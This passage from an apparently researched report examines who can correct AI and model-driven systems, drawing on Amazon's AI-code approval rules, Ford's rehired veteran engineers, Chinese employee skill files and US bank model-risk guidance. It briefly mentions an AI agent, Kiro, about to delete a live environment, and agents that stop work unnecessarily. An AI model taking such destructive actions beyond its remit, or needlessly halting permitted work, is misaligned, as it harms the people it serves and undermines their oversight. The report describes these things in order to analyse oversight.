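Companies can also follow Sure's recommendation that an agent hold or narrow an action, or refer it to a person, when sources disagree or nobody has clear authority. In the pricing example, an agent could compare the wiki page with the service's live configuration, find that the setting reached every region and ask the pricing team what to do. An agent that read only the wiki would find no conflict, however old the page was. Sure's framework is a conceptual proposal by a single author, and a company that adopted it would have to find out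 for itself how often its agents stopped unnecessarily.

When a service fails at night, it also makes sense to let the engineer on duty use these controls to withdraw an agent's credentials and roll back its changes without asking anyone. Waiting for a manager could let the damage spread, while halting an agent by mistake usually causes some delay. The service's owner should have to approve restoring the agent's access.

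### Senior approval for AI-assisted changes

The Financial Times reported in March that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* pointed out that Amazon already had ordinary code review, so only a separate approval for AI output would be new. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement.

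Other reports describe a temporary measure that applied to systems according to their importance. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the reset covered about 335 systems that directly affect customers, including ordering and payments. According to NDTV, which cites Business Insider, engineers had to document changes before deploying them, and Treadwell told staff that the measures would add "controlled friction" to the most important parts of the shop. If these rules applied to every change, with or without AI, they would be consistent with Amazon's denial.

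The reported rule would have had some value. A senior engineer who has worked on a pricing service for years may know that a setting reaches every region, even if the wiki is wrong. She can ask a junior colleague where an idea came from and refuse the change if the answer is unconvincing. In December, a second person who saw that Kiro was about to delete a live environment could have stopped it.

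The rule might still have missed the wiki incident. That incident involved no AI-written code, so the engineer would have had to recognise that following an AI tool's advice made the change AI-assisted, and then declare it. As reported, the rule also placed no such requirement on senior engineers, who can receive the same bad advice from the same wiki. A reviewer who sees only the altered lines will not know that they are based on an old wiki page. A company could fix this fairly easily by requiring every approval request to link to the documents behind the change.

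The larger burden is on senior engineers' time. Suppose a senior engineer approves changes for five others, who each make four AI-assisted changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, she spends five hours a day on approvals. If AI tools double the number of changes, she needs ten hours. She can let the queue grow or spend less time on each change, and tired reviewers are more likely to accept what they are shown. Liguori describes the same pressure at Amazon, where faster implementation moves the bottleneck to review and decisions.

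Amazon was also cutting staff. Roytburg reports that it cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that they were dealing with more urgent incidents each day as a result, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages. Quinn objected that mandatory peer review "requires the very humans Amazon has been laying off". He may be right, but Roytburg says the October cuts mostly affected middle managers, and the published totals do not show how many senior engineers left.

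Engineers were already spending more of their time on review before these cuts. In *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*, Jacobs summarises interviews from 2025 in which engineers described teams that had shrunk by half while their expected output stayed the same. Many spent less time thinking up solutions and more time checking AI-generated code. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that nearly 80% of AI-generated code reviews had shipped without further changes. That could mean that the work was good, or that the people responsible were too busy to examine it closely.

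A company with few senior engineers would do better to require their approval only for changes that could affect many customers or would be hard to reverse. Junior engineers could then change an internal test page with ordinary review, but an AI agent would need approval from someone who understood the payment system before deleting part of it. Amazon seems to have taken a similar approach in its reported reset, which covered 335 systems.

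### What Amazon told its engineers about judgement

An approval rule also depends on whether engineers feel free to reject an AI tool's work, and Amazon gave them mixed signals during 2026. Mint's *Amazon tells its engineers to avoid the 'bleeding edge'* describes principles that the retail division adopted in the spring. One committed it to giving up some performance and cost savings to "maintain human understanding and traceability". Meanwhile, some employees were reportedly running agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial ranking of AI use called Kirorank. Amazon closed the ranking in May, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. ("Tokenmaxxing" means inflating one's use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.)

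On 27 October, Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, calls token use, AI tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures, and prefers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes. Osmonbekov quotes the memo as telling engineers that if AI does not help with a piece of work, "that is a finding, not a failing". They should document the reason, share it with their peers and take it to their manager, as being able to explain where AI falls short shows the judgement Amazon wants.

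This makes it easier for an engineer to question a tool, because she can present her objection as part of her job, but it does not remove the pressure to use AI. Terkowitz expects AI to be central to software engineering and warns that people who do not learn to use it risk being left behind. The memo also states that the flawed measures correlate well with the results that matter. Managers are to find out why the tenth of their staff who use AI least use it so little, and to check whether the heaviest users produce more. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds that managers must use the tools on real projects themselves, which should help them judge whether an engineer's objection is sound.

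The passage about findings concerns an engineer's own work. If she had distrusted the advice from the old wiki page, she could have ignored it and told her manager why. But that would only have been an override, and the page would have stayed in the index.

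## Ford's rehired engineers and China's employee skill files: who can correct a system after the experts leave

Once the person who wrote an outdated wiki page leaves the company, there may be nobody to ask what the page should say. Ford executives told reporters in June 2026 that the company's automated quality systems had disappointed them, and that experienced engineers had left before Ford captured what they knew. Ford responded by hiring hundreds of veteran engineers. Some other employers instead record what their staff know in skill files, so that an AI agent can continue the work after they leave.

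### What Ford's automated checks lacked

Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had "mistakenly" thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding it the existing design requirements. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* also quotes Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, who said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Jacobs writes in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers* that much of what the departed engineers knew was undocumented. They had built up this knowledge over several generations of vehicles, and it never made it into the tools' training data.

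In one invented example, the design requirements for a coolant hose give the temperature and pressure it must withstand. An engineer who worked on an earlier truck remembers a hose that met both requirements but wore through because the engine rocked under heavy loads and pushed it against a bracket. Her team moved the bracket, but nobody added a clearance rule to the requirements. Years later, an AI tool checks a new design against every requirement and passes a hose in the same bad position. A young engineer who never saw the worn hose has no reason to doubt the result.

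### What the veterans can do

Ford told Fortune that it had hired more than 350 experienced specialists (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). The hiring took three years. Some of the engineers had worked at Ford before, and others came from its suppliers. Dar, in *Ford rehired veteran engineers after AI fell short on quality*, writes that Ford "rehired, hired, or promoted" them, so some had apparently never left. Ford's press release (2026) puts the number at roughly 300.

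The veterans run mandatory weekly design reviews, where they look for likely failures before a design reaches the factory. They also train younger engineers and have reprogrammed some of the AI tools. In the hose example, a veteran at a review would ask about the clearance, and the design team would move the bracket. That alone would override only one output. To make the tool flag the next badly placed hose, someone would have to add the missing requirement or add the old failure to the training data. Ford's veterans seem to make this kind of correction too, since Jacobs reports that they help decide how the company collects and interprets data and feeds it into its models.

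The arrangement gives the veterans two of the things an overseer needs. They have time because Ford has freed them from daily production schedules, and some standing because design teams cannot skip the reviews. But Ford's statements do not cover what happens when a reviewer and the manager of a late vehicle programme disagree. A reviewer who can hold the design back has something close to the effective challenge that bank supervisors want, but if she can only advise, the manager can go ahead despite her objections.

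Ford still uses AI. In 33 plants, a smartphone camera system checks details such as hose and electrical connections and alerts an operator to fix any problem before the part moves down the line. Ford has also added more than 100,000 AI-driven tests of vehicle software. The veterans' knowledge therefore matters both because they catch faults themselves and because Ford wants its tools to catch more of them.

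### How much of Ford's recovery the veterans explain

On 25 June 2026, the day after the executives' call with reporters, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in an annual survey of new cars by the research company JD Power, up from tenth the year before. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said the fall in warranty and recall costs was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Galhotra said the veterans were "at the heart" of the turnaround.

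The rehired engineers may well have helped, but Ford changed much else during the same years. Its press release describes a 2023 reorganisation that put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality teams under Galhotra. Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It overhauled its software testing and brought suppliers into the design process earlier, and it credits the earlier supplier involvement with a 30% fall in problems at vehicle launches. The press release does not mention that AI had fallen short. In the web version, Ford (2026) lists five reasons for the improvement, one of which is the veteran engineers and another of which includes AI vision systems for factory workers.

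The survey results also call for caution, because the industry average improved along with Ford's score. JD Power (2026) counts the problems owners report per 100 vehicles. Ford's score fell by 41 points to 152, so it must have been 193 the year before, almost the same as the industry average of 192. That average fell to 175, its biggest one-year improvement since 1997. Keeping pace with it would account for 17 of Ford's 41 points.

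Software work may account for a good part of the remaining 24 points. Ford said its largest improvement was in infotainment (screens, phone connections and the like), where it did 11 or 12 points better than the industry average, depending on the version of its announcement. That is about half of its overall lead. According to Ford's press release, the veterans work in vehicle engineering and review blueprints, while a separate team of 40 people checks software quality. Some veterans may have worked on software too, but the infotainment result is weak evidence that reviewing hoses and brackets helped.

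JD Power's survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership, and a hose that rubs against a bracket may take years to fail. Recalls would eventually reveal such a fault. Ford was still America's most recalled carmaker in June 2026, but Galhotra called recalls a lagging indicator and could not say when the number would fall. The description is fair, because many of the recalled vehicles were designed before the reviews began. The delay also means that the best evidence on the veterans' work does not exist yet. A better test would compare vehicles designed before the reviews began with those designed after, at the same age, and preferably separate the models reviewed most thoroughly.

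The executives' account of the original failure is easier to believe than their account of the recovery, because companies do not usually volunteer that an expensive technology disappointed them. But they described the failure just before good news, and as a problem they had already solved.

### Whether Ford dismissed the engineers because of AI

Many headlines told a simpler story, in which Ford replaced its engineers with AI, regretted it and hired them back. IBTimes UK's *AI Backfires at Ford* states that Ford sacked hundreds of engineers in favour of AI, but names no source. *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) makes the claim in its headline but gives no evidence for it. The claim also reached a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its entry, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead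 to Recalls* (OECD, 2026), has a summary labelled as AI-written, which says that Ford replaced experienced engineers with AI systems.

Other outlets report Poon's remarks differently. According to Assembly Magazine, he said many of the most experienced engineers had retired or left before Ford built their knowledge into its AI systems. Outlook Business' *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI* similarly reports that Ford had not preserved their knowledge before they left. Neither outlet says they left because of AI.

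Financial Express' *AI no match for engineers*, citing CNBC, reports that Ford had about 5,300 fewer salaried employees in 2025 than at its peak in 2020, a fall of about 15%. Some of the 350 may have been among those who left, but the figure covers every kind of office job and every reason for leaving, and the veterans who came from suppliers cannot have lost jobs at Ford. The evidence supports the claim that Ford lost experienced people and relied too much on automation, but not that it dismissed those people because of AI.

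Even a company that never dismisses anyone because of AI will lose its experts to retirement, so it can end up with the same knowledge gap as one that cuts jobs.

Motor1 suggests that the veterans' success may be only a temporary victory for human workers, because Ford is using them to improve its AI. If Ford let them go after training the tools on their knowledge, the tools would work well until new vehicles failed in new ways, and by then the people who could recognise what the tools were missing would have left again.

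### Turning a colleague into a file

In the spring of 2026, a joke about copying departing employees spread widely online in China. It began with colleague.skill, a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026) reports that more than 6,600 people gave it a star, GitHub's form of bookmark, in its first five days. Users were to upload a former colleague's emails, work messages, documents and screenshots, and receive an AI agent that could do the colleague's job. The project's description welcomed people to "cyber immortality". Fans added that the agent would even know when the colleague would have blamed somebody else. Other developers soon produced boss.skill and ex.skill.

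The project's popularity shows that people reacted strongly to the idea, but not that the copies work. There is better evidence from developers of programs that imitate Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese education consultant who died in March 2026. Several told a Chinese newspaper that the resemblance was only 50 to 60%. They were guessing at how much the programs sounded like him, which is easier to achieve than giving a student advice as good as his. They also had a great deal of material to work from, including his books and interviews, whereas most office workers leave little that explains how they think.

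There is less evidence about what employers do. The World of Chinese reports that some have begun to require staff to package their work as skills, but names none. *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026) cites reports in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that companies in China used former employees' chat histories, documents and patterns of decisions to train "AI digital workers", which then continued the employees' tasks. Qian and Yu give no figures for how many companies have done this or how well the digital workers perform.

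Qian and Yu also cite a Reuters report that Meta has introduced software to record its employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes so that it can train AI systems and build agents. These recordings capture knowledge in a different form from a skill file. Suppose a payroll specialist opens a contract, checks its start date and then changes a tax code. The recording contains these actions in order, but not her reason for checking the date. A model trained on thousands of such recordings might learn to make the same check without any record of why it matters. She could point out a mistake in a skill file, but not in the model's weights.

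### When nobody can correct the copy

Qian and Yu, who work at two Chinese universities, argue that skill files expose a responsibility gap. People tend to treat a copy's output as the original person's judgement, but that person usually cannot revise the copy, control its use or contest the consequences. Responsibility is spread among the developers who designed the system, the organisation that deployed it and the colleagues who use it, none of whom can fully account for what the system does.

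In an invented example, a purchasing manager at a factory writes a skill file about her job before she leaves in March. In one step, she instructs the agent to waive the penalty when a certain supplier delivers up to ten days late. She had agreed to this while the supplier moved to a new building, and meant to end it in June. She didn't write down the reason, and in September the agent is still waiving penalties.

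Her successor can open the file and delete the line in less than a minute, but he does not know whether it is a mistake, a temporary favour or part of a long-term deal. If it is part of a deal, deleting it will break the factory's word to a supplier it depends on. The IT administrator can withdraw the whole file but knows even less about the supplier. The former manager could settle the question in one phone call, but she has no access to the file and no duty to answer. She may not know that the agent still uses it. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, nobody has both the successor's causal power and the former manager's epistemic access.

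The finance department may also blame the former manager if the agent's messages describe the waiver as her standing instruction. It may conclude that she was careless with the factory's money. She cannot reply, because she does not see the messages.

The gap can be narrower than this. The successor could ring the supplier or search old emails, and after a year in the job he may know more about the suppliers than the file records. The gap is widest when the employer leaves the job unfilled because the agent seems to be doing it, since nobody then acquires the knowledge to notice a mistake. Rare cases are also a weak point, because a successor may not meet one for years. Qian and Yu argue from examples and do not measure how often companies have this gap.

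They also describe a draft Chinese regulation on digital human services that divides duties among technology providers, service providers, users and the platforms that distribute the services. Users would share duties such as reviewing content and responding to risks. As they describe it, the person whose knowledge went into the system has no role.

### Why workers hold back, and what goes missing

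Chinese office workers responded to the skill files with jokes, one of which The World of Chinese translates as "My skill has been uploaded, and my desk has been cleared." Michelle (2026) reports in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* that some workers elsewhere are withholding expertise from colleagues for fear that their employers will use it to train AI. The energy executive in Call's essay did much the same by developing his new methods in private tools.

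Withholding is hard to detect because people who hold back can still provide a lot of accurate material. Suppose the purchasing manager handled 200 late deliveries a year, settling 180 with a simple rule and 20 by judging what each supplier could manage. If she records only the rule, everything in her file is true. The factory then tests an agent that uses her file on 50 of those deliveries, of which about five are likely to be difficult. The agent gets the rest right and scores about 90%, which may look good enough to put it to work. But the difficult deliveries may be the ones that decide whether the factory has to stop production. If the factory asks her to choose the test cases, she can leave out the difficult ones and the agent will score 100%.

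An employer also cannot easily tell whether an expert is unwilling or unable to explain something. Even XCON's willing experts left gaps in their explanations, which McDermott found by showing them the program's mistakes. That method works only if the experts are still around when the mistakes appear and want to help.

Withholding knowledge does more damage when workers keep it from colleagues as well as from the AI system. A colleague who learned the difficult cases from the purchasing manager could notice that her file left them out. If she stops teaching him, the factory loses the person most likely to correct the file after she leaves, and perhaps the only one who could do the work with the agent switched off.

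Workers who fear losing their jobs have a sensible reason to withhold what they know, so protection against dismissal might make them more willing to share it. Courts in several Chinese cities have offered some protection. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou, surnamed Wei, whose employer dismissed him after AI took over his work. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to pay him 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) on top of the 41,000 yuan it had already paid. The judge said employers should offer such workers another position or training before ending their contracts.

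The ruling gave Wei money but no say over the system that took over his work. Other workers cannot count on the same result. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, said that the Chinese state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. An employee deciding how much to put in a skill file may reasonably conclude that a court case several months after losing the job is poor protection.

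### Why employers want the knowledge

Employers have good reasons to capture what their staff know, as Ford's case shows. Its engineers left with knowledge that could have prevented faults in later cars, and the company had to search for experienced people to replace it. If somebody had recorded the story of the worn hose, Ford could have kept the lesson even after every engineer who remembered it had retired. A good record also helps new staff and spares experts from answering the same question every week.

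Employers can also say that they paid for the work. The purchasing manager dealt with suppliers on the factory's time and learned as much from bad decisions as from good ones. But Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, told The World of Chinese that the tacit knowledge that workers develop on the job should in principle belong to them, and that future contracts should define who may use it and within what limits. Qian and Yu point out that it is often hard to tell whether a skill came from the employer's training or the worker's own development. They add that existing law does not settle the matter, because data protection law covers personal data and intellectual property law covers authored works, and a way of judging suppliers is not clearly either.

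Settling who owns the knowledge would decide who gets paid for it, but it would not fix the ten-day waiver. A factory could have an undisputed right to the file and still employ nobody who understood it. An employer has the strongest case for capturing knowledge when it also keeps people who can question and correct what it has captured.

### Ways to keep someone who can correct the system

Four remedies would give somebody a better chance of correcting the file. They would work differently in the purchasing example.

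| Remedy | What happens to the ten-day waiver | What the factory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retained experts with review power | An experienced buyer asks about it at a regular review and removes it | A buyer with enough time and the authority to change the file |
| Paid recall of former staff | The successor phones the former manager, who explains that it should have ended in June | A contract with her, and somebody who notices the problem |
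| A right for the source person to amend or withdraw the file | The former manager removes the line herself | A way for her to see the file and learn that it is still in use |
| Retirement of the file when its source leaves | The agent stops applying it in March | Someone who can do the work without the file |

Retained experts are the most useful because they can find mistakes that nobody has reported. Their cost is modest for a company of Ford's size. If each of the 350 veterans cost $200,000 a year (an assumed figure), the total would be $70 million. Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, so the veterans would pay for themselves if they cut that by about 1.5%. A factory with one purchasing manager has no such team to keep. Retained experts also have to keep working with new products and suppliers, or their knowledge will go out of date along with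 the file.

Paid recall suits smaller employers better. The factory could pay the former manager a fee to be available for ten hours during the year after she leaves. She would only supply the missing knowledge, so somebody at the factory would still have to be able to change the file. That person would also have to suspect a mistake, and would have little reason to if the agent waived penalties and the supplier didn't complain. If the former manager has joined a competitor by then, neither she nor the factory may want to talk.

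A right to amend or withdraw the file would help the person copied most. Qian and Yu call for meaningful ways for people to permit or limit the use of their knowledge, though they do not explain how this would work after someone leaves. A former employee with full control could withdraw a file in the middle of a busy week, out of anger or to demand more money. Her knowledge would also go out of date, so a correction she made months after leaving might be wrong. A narrower right seems better. She could have her name taken off the file and report errors to its knowledge owner, who would have to answer her within a fixed time. Unions or works councils could negotiate these terms for all employees, so that nobody had to bargain alone when leaving. This right would achieve less for a model trained on recorded clicks, because the developers might have to retrain the model to act on her report.

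Retiring every file when its source leaves would prevent an agent from following forgotten instructions for years. It would also discard the knowledge just when the employer most needs it, leaving the factory in much the same position as Ford. Under a milder rule, the agent could draft waivers but not send them, starting on the manager's last day. Her successor would check each step in the file against recent deliveries, and the agent would regain its permissions one step at a time as he took over as knowledge owner. He would need to handle some deliveries without the agent during the months of handover, because people who rely on AI can lose skills or never acquire them.

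Before the manager leaves, the factory could also make the file easier to correct by asking her to write down a reason and an end date for every exception. For the waiver, she would add one more line saying that the supplier was moving and that the arrangement ended in June. She is more likely to write it if she does not expect to lose her job because of the file.

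## Banks: independent experts with the standing to change or limit a model

Ford's statements do not make clear whether a veteran engineer can hold back a design when the manager of a late programme objects. American bank supervisors addressed a similar question in 2011, when they told banks that the people who check a model need enough influence to get it changed, and that risk-control staff should be able to restrict its use. In April 2026 the supervisors replaced this guidance with a shorter version that contains less about reviewers' authority and leaves out generative AI.

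The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that used statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates, such as the chance that a borrower would fail to repay. The inputs could be entirely expert judgement as long as the output was a number. A bank that turned its loan officers' opinions of customers into a score therefore had a model. A tool that answered questions in words generally fell outside the definition, but the supervisors added in a footnote that such tools also needed a "rigorous control process".

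The supervisors wanted banks to guard against models that were wrong and against using sound models for purposes their makers had not designed them for. The second danger resembles what happened when hospitals in Asia received cancer advice based on one New York hospital's preferences.

### Incentives, competence and influence

The main safeguard was effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC described as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who could find a model's limitations and get it changed. They wrote that it "depends on a combination of incentives, competence, and influence."

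A reviewer whose bonus depends on a trading desk's profits has a reason to approve the desk's model. The supervisors wanted banks to base reviewers' pay and appraisals partly on how critical and unbiased their reviews were. They also wanted reviewers to be separate from developers, but developers could do some of the checking if somebody independent examined that work.

A competent reviewer understands both the mathematics and the business that uses the model. She can learn a lot from the developer but should not rely on his account alone.

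Reviewers' influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and support from senior managers. The supervisors suggested that a practical sign of influence is a record of cases where a review led the bank to change a model or how it used one. If a review group has approved all 200 models it has seen, the bank may have excellent developers, or it may be that nobody listens to the reviewers.

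Banks cannot rely on a model's users to question it. A manager will readily question a model that makes her results look bad, but she has little reason to do so when it makes them look good.

### What each control lets a reviewer do

Suppose a bank has a model that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan. Its developers built it from ten years of loans to shops and restaurants and from loan officers' ratings of the owners. A reviewer in the risk department has to decide whether the bank can rely on it.

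SR 11-7 asked banks to keep an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry should include the model's purpose, inputs, restrictions, validation dates and the people responsible for it. The reviewer can use it to find out whom to question. She may also find that a second model uses the default estimates to calculate how much the bank should set aside for losses, so an error in the first would spread to the second. She cannot review a model that nobody has listed, which is why the supervisors also wanted internal auditors to check that the inventory was complete.

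The model's written purpose limits it to loans of up to $250,000 to shops and restaurants. If a branch starts using it for farms, the reviewer can object without first proving that the scores for farms are wrong. The branch has to show that the new use is valid.

Before the bank uses the model, she validates it by examining its design and data and testing it on loans that the developers did not use to build it. Under SR 11-7 she should have "explicit authority to challenge developers and users" and to take her findings to more senior people. If she finds serious flaws, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the developers fix the flaws. If they cannot do so within the model's design, the bank should reject the model.

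The supervisors wrote that control staff "should have the authority to restrict the use of models". The reviewer's department could allow the model to decide loans below $100,000 and require a loan officer to decide larger ones. It could also let the bank use a model temporarily before finishing the review, but the supervisors wanted other controls on these exceptions, such as a deadline for the review.

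**Monitoring.** After a year, the reviewer compares the model's estimates with what happened. If it predicted 20 defaults in 1,000 loans and there were 45, she can ask the developers to adjust or rebuild it. She also looks at overrides. Say that loan officers lent to 100 businesses that the model would have refused. The model expected 15 of them to default, but only three did. The officers evidently know something that the model lacks, and the supervisors regarded such a pattern as a sign that a model needs revision. (The reverse kind of override is harder to learn from, because a business that an officer turned away has no loan on which to default.)

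SR 11-7 was least specific about withdrawing a model already in use. Senior managers had a general duty to take prompt remedial action, but the supervisors did not specify who could withdraw a model. A department that can restrict a model can nearly withdraw it by reducing its limit to zero. It would be clearer to name the person who can stop the model, and to keep the loan officers' old scoring sheet as a fallback. The supervisors did ask banks to plan for losing a model bought from a vendor, and to keep as much knowledge of it as possible in-house.

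### The London Whale: a new model that halved the reported risk

In January 2012, nine months after the supervisors issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio in its Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of excess deposits. The office's London traders were buying and selling credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The positions grew so large that they became known as the London Whale trades, and they lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened from interviews, the bank's emails and the findings of its own task force.

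The model measured value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in one day in ordinary markets. JPMorgan averaged the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, and expected losses to exceed this average on about five days in 100. The VaR limit was $95 million for the investment office and $125 million for the whole bank.

On 16 January the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit for four days. The traders could have sold some of their positions, but the bank instead raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time it expected to have approved a new VaR model for the office. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, agreed to the increase in an email that read "I approve." He later told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he could normally make such a decision in seconds,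 relying on his risk managers' recommendation.

Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, had designed the new model. He had never designed a VaR model before. His supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, ran the trading operation whose risk the model would measure, and Hagan said Martin-Artajo pressed him hard to finish quickly.

The traders had a reasonable argument for replacing the old model. If it had been accurate, losses should have exceeded its estimate on about 12 or 13 days a year, but according to Hagan they had never done so in the previous year, so the model may well have overstated the risk. But the traders also stood to gain from a lower estimate. The bank had told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. In December, Martin-Artajo had proposed a reduction of $13 billion, of which $7 billion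 would come from changing models, including $500 million from the VaR model.

### The hurried approval

The Model Review Group, part of the bank's risk division, had to approve the new model. On 23 January, Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The group noticed that staff would calculate VaR by hand in spreadsheets and called the process "error prone". It asked for plans to fix this and other problems, with completion dates. Nobody set dates, and the office never completed the plans.

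The bank would normally run a new model alongside the old one for several months and investigate any differences. This time the group did only limited testing and did not compare the two models' results. On 27 January, staff agreed by email that if the January tests looked all right, they should start using the model before the group had finished its review. The group approved it on 30 January. The bank's task force later found some evidence that the pressure had sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the flaws.

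On 27 January, the first day it covered, the new model put the office's VaR at $66 million, half the old model's figure of $132 million. Hagan told the subcommittee that he had not known about the drop at the time and was very surprised by its size. He could not explain exactly why his model produced lower figures, because he had never fully understood the old one.

The bank then made a second mistake by leaving the limit at $95 million, despite a recommendation to cut it to $70 million. When a new model halves the measured risk and the limit stays the same, traders can take about twice as much risk as before. Between the end of 2011 and the end of March 2012, the portfolio's net notional value (the face value of its contracts, which is much larger than the amount it could lose) grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. On 6 April, VaR was $68 million under the new model, which was within the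 limit. Under the old model it would have been $192 million, twice the office's limit and well above the $125 million limit for the whole bank.

### The spreadsheet error

Hagan also ran the model, although he worked for the trading side. He told the subcommittee that he had never received enough money to build an automatic data feed, so he entered figures into several spreadsheets each trading day, often for hours. He did not discover the resulting errors until April or May. The model also contained a component that the review group had never tested or approved.

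Some of the errors affected hazard rates (how likely a company is to default over a given period) and the correlations between investments. According to the task force, one error probably halved the volatility (the size of the ups and downs) in the calculation. If a price that typically moves by 4% is entered as moving by 2%, the estimated losses shrink and the portfolio looks much safer than it is.

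This error may not explain the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million, because the new model also differed from the old one by design. Before anybody knew about the error, the traders had expected the new model to reduce VaR by 44%. The subcommittee did not work out how much of the fall came from each cause.

Other measures gave better warnings. In late February, one estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year of severe market stress. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage". He later said he meant that they were unreliable. The actual loss was very close to the estimate. That was partly luck, since the measure estimates losses in an extreme year and doesn't forecast the actual loss, but the estimate should have led someone to ask why VaR was so low.

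Ina Drew, who headed the office, stopped the trading on 23 March after the portfolio broke a different limit, but she did not order the traders to reduce the existing positions. In May, after the trades had become public, the bank withdrew the new model and went back to the old one. The withdrawal was fairly easy because the bank had an old model to return to, and it could have done this in February.

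### What the reviewers lacked

The Model Review Group worked outside the trading operation and was competent enough to find the problem with the spreadsheets. It could have refused approval until the office had automated the calculation. An OCC official told the subcommittee that the reviewers should have held firm in late January, when the pressure was greatest. The office's own risk managers were in a weaker position. The task force found that some of them did not feel independent or empowered enough to question the traders' strategies.

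SR 11-7 already covered most of what went wrong. In it, the supervisors warned that spreadsheets were especially prone to error, recommended comparing an adjusted model with its predecessor, and wanted deadlines for temporary exceptions. They also predicted that users would not challenge a model that worked in their favour. The OCC itself received copies of emails about the new model in January and asked no questions. Detailed guidance alone evidently did not give the reviewers enough power, which is relevant to how much banks lost when the supervisors shortened the guidance.

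### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The three agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to bring about change |
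| Reviewers' authority | Explicit authority to challenge developers and users | No separate statement beyond effective challenge |
| Restricting a model | Control staff should have the authority | Limits on use are one possible control, with nobody named to impose them |
| Use beyond the original purpose | Banks should verify that the extension is valid | Banks should consider further analysis and review their controls |
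| Regular review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Overrides | Banks should track the reasons and results | No discussion |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

The three agencies kept the central idea. They still want experts who can "effect appropriate changes" throughout a model's life, and still warn that "using a model beyond its intended purpose introduces additional uncertainty and risk". A reviewer who finds a branch using the small-business model for farms can object on much the same grounds as before.

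She has less to cite if the branch ignores her. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the agencies now put less emphasis on independence in validation. They write that the quality of a validation depends on how rigorous and effective it is "rather than on organizational structure". Supervisors had already written in 2011 that banks should judge independence by actions and outcomes, so the change is smaller than it may seem. The London Whale case gives the new wording some support, since the review group approved the model despite having a separate reporting line. But the case does not show that separation is useless, because Hagan reported to the head of trading and the pressure came from there.

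The agencies also give "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model before validation is complete. They then expect the bank to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restrictions or closer monitoring. JPMorgan's traders could easily have described their situation in January 2012 as urgent. A bank would be wise to let somebody outside the business decide what counts as urgent, and to make permission for early use expire on a fixed date unless the reviewers renew it.

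### Whether the lighter guidance weakens reviewers

SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. SR 11-7 was also guidance, not regulation, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", and Orrick reports that it led banks to invest substantially in compliance.

Supervisors can still act when poor management of models breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. In November 2012, the OCC called JPMorgan's management of its VaR models "an unsafe and unsound banking practice", and it could presumably reach the same conclusion about a similar case today. The difference is likely to matter before a bank gets into trouble. An examiner who finds that a bank's reviewers cannot restrict a model can no longer criticise the bank simply for departing from the guidance. A reviewer arguing with a head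 of trading can also no longer say that supervisors expect reviewers to have the authority to restrict models.

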